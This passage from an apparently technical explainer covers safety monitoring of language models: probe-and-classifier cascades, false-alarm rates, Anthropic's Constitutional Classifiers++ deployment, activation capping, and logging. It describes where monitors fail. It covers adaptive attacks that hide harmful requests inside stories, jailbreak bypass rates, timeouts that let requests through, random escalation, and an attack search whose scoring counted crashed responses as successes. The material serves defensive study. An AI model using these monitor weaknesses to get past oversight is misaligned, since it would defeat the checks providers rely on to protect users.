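Training on long inputs also solved the length problem, but it took 22 times the resources. The better way of combining scores worked nearly as well with only short training inputs.

The team compared the methods overall using a weighted error that counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. It was 6.18% for the simple average, 2.64% for the selected probe and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. One passage ranks a variant of the selected probe above all the language models, but the main table puts that variant at 2.50%, behind both Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The overall errors in the table also correspond to a weight of 2 for missed attacks, although the text gives 5. Small differences in the ranking therefore don't mean much, but the large improvement on long inputs doesn't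 depend on the weights.

### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

Kramár and colleagues then combined the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade. The cascade treats inputs that the probe scores below a lower threshold as harmless and those above an upper threshold as attacks. Flash, which takes more compute than the probe, classifies only the inputs in between.

The error was lowest, and lower than for either classifier alone, when 8% of cases went to Flash (about 3% according to an appendix). Sending more cases to Flash raised the error again, so the probe must be right about some inputs that Flash gets wrong. A cheaper setting still had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

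To test adaptive attacks, the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each harmful request as a story that hid its purpose. The selected probe missed 42.5% of these requests and Flash missed 20.7%. Another probe missed only 3.9%, but it also flagged 44% of harmless long inputs. The team concludes that its techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

The long inputs in these tests were ordinary code, so the model may well have processed them normally. But in a degenerate state, a probe would read the same distorted hidden states that caused the problem, so a probe score that indicates a harmless input shouldn't cancel an alarm for an unusual state.

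The evidence for the various checks is uneven:

| Check | Closest test | Status for degenerate states |
|---|---|---|
| Glitch-token lookup | Full vocabularies of ten models | Tested |
| Repetition filters on text | Strings that got past OpenAI's first filter; 50 looping outputs | Partly tested |
| Perplexity filter with a lower limit | Tests of upper limits only | Proposal |
| Loop detector on activations | Loops in six open models | Tested for loops only |
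| Norm and sink alarms | Measurements during repetition, but no alarm | Proposal |
| Mahalanobis distance | Unfamiliar conversations and deliberately altered models | Proposal |
| Probes for harmful requests | Cyberattack requests in very long inputs | Tested for length, not for repetition or glitch tokens |

### Why most alarms are false

A monitor can be accurate and still produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 is an attack, and a monitor detects 90% of attacks with a false positive rate of 0.1%. In ten million requests there are 100 attacks. The monitor flags 90 of these, along with about 10,000 harmless requests, so the share of alarms that are real is

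$$\frac{90}{90+10{,}000}\approx0.9\%$$

If the service refused every flagged request, it would turn away about 111 harmless ones for each attack it stopped. A second check can lower that number. If it confirms 95% of the real attacks and 1% of the false alarms, about 86 attacks and 100 harmless requests remain flagged, so 46% of the final alarms are real. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both react to unusual text, for example, the second will confirm many of the first one's false alarms.

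*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a cascade of this kind at Anthropic, designed to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe scores every exchange as Claude writes its answer. If the score is high, a second classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. Training averages the scores over 16 tokens, and the live system uses a moving average, so that a single high-scoring token doesn't raise an alarm.

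Anthropic ran this cascade on real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. Nobody has published the true rate of attacks. If it were one in 100,000, the system would raise 50 flags for every attack, so at most 2% of the flags could be correct.

Human testers found one serious way around the system in about 198,000 attempts, a rate of 0.005 per thousand, compared with 0.019 for an earlier version. With only one discovery, the true rate could be as high as about 0.028 per thousand, so these figures alone don't prove that the new system is harder to break. The separate comparison of probes and classifiers on recorded jailbreaks used inputs of up to 20,000 tokens and didn't test longer contexts.

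False alarms add up over a long agent run just as rule violations do, so providers should measure the false-alarm rate per completed task as well as per request.

### Choosing a response

The right response depends on what the alarm detected and how sure it is.

| Response | Best suited to | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Clearly harmful requests, or inputs beyond the tested length | Turns away harmless users and shows attackers where the limit is |
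| Re-tokenize | Known glitch tokens | Doesn't help with any other cause |
| Shorten | Repetition that the task doesn't need | May change the meaning |
| Escalate | Uncertain cases | Takes time, and the second check may fail on the same input |
| Hold activations in range | A known fault inside the model | Needs control of the model and may disturb ordinary text |

Re-tokenizing is the safest automatic response because it leaves the text unchanged, and a service can do it without waiting for a monitor to flag the input. In natural texts that contained glitch tokens, Tang and colleagues' replacements for those tokens lowered the model's prediction loss by 8.4% on average.

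Shortening repetitive input is riskier. Software could replace 5,000 copies of a word with 20 copies and a note of the original number. That is enough for most questions about the text, but not for a request to check a data file for errors. The service should tell the user what it removed and must not shorten its own safety instructions.

When an input is escalated, the second model should receive only the user's request and the flagged passage, because guardrails catch far less in long texts. If the case depends on fragments scattered through the input, the second model still needs the whole text. The software should hold an agent's next action until the second model returns a decision.

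A service also has to decide what to do when a check returns no answer. In early work on automated attacks, Kramár and colleagues found that the search had begun producing prompts so long that they crashed the servers, because the scoring counted a missing response as a success. A live monitor would have the same weakness if it let requests through after a timeout. For uncertain or risky requests, a missing result should count as an alarm.

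The same input should also get the same decision every time. If the service chooses at random which cases to escalate, an attacker can repeat a request until it gets through.

### Holding activations within a normal range

The remaining response is to correct the hidden states while the model runs. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, developed a method for this called activation capping. They recorded hidden states while a model answered as its usual assistant and while it played 275 other roles. The difference between the averages gives a direction $v$, the Assistant Axis. During use, the software changes each hidden state $h$ as follows:

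$$h\leftarrow h-v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0)$$

where $\langle h,v\rangle$ is the component of $h$ along $v$, with $v$ scaled to length one, and $\tau$ is the lowest value allowed. If $\tau$ is 10 and the component is 4, the software adds $6v$ and the component becomes 10. If the component is already 15, nothing changes.

They set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of the recorded values and applied the cap to 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Harmful responses to jailbreaks that assign the model a role fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four benchmarks. They chose the layers and the cap using these same tests, so the benefit on new prompts could be smaller. In a few long conversations where the model had drifted into encouraging delusions or isolation, the cap also led to safer answers.

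Lu and colleagues did not test degenerate states, and there are reasons to doubt that this cap would repair them. It corrects one direction and does not change a spike in any other. Even if the assistant component meets the minimum, such a spike would still shrink it during normalization, as it does the refusal signal. The cap also operates in the later layers, long after the sink neurons have acted. For repetition in Llama-like models, the sink patch is a better version of the same idea because it limits the neurons that cause the fault.

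A cap set on one kind of text may not suit another. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that caps set in English for Qwen3 32B did not transfer to other languages. If a language's normal states lie below the English cap, the cap will keep altering ordinary answers. If they lie far above it, the cap may allow a large drift before it takes effect. Before using a cap, a provider should compare it with normal activations in each language the service supports.

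### Logging and retesting

To make an alarm reproducible, the log should record the sampling settings, the response, every score with its threshold, and the versions of the model, tokenizer and chat template. It should also record the token IDs before and after any replacement, because the same text can reach the model as different tokens. For an activation alarm, it should include the layer, the position and the entry with the largest value.

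Storing every hidden state is impractical. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 entries per state, one token takes about 262 kilobytes at two bytes per number, and a 1,000-token request takes about 260 megabytes. A provider can keep a few summary numbers for every request and save full recordings only for requests that trigger an alarm and for a small random sample. Flagged text may contain private data or leaked training data, so it needs restricted access and a deletion date.

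The random sample helps keep the baseline up to date, but it won't show how many attacks the monitor misses. If one request in 100,000 is an attack and the monitor detects 90% of attacks, about one request in a million is a missed attack. Reviewing 10,000 unflagged requests would have about a 1% chance of finding one. To measure detection, the provider has to regularly send its own test inputs through the live service, including long repetitions, glitch tokens and harmful requests at several lengths.

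Probes and distance alarms depend on the baseline, so after any change to the weights or the serving setup, the provider should record a new baseline, recalculate the means and covariances, and check the probes before relying on them. After a change inside the model, the provider should also repeat the ordinary regression tests.

The provider can first run the new monitor alongside the old one without acting on the new one's results, as Anthropic did for a month, to see how many real requests it would flag. The provider also has to rerun the planted tests on the new version before switching over, because the trial run doesn't show whether the monitor still detects attacks.
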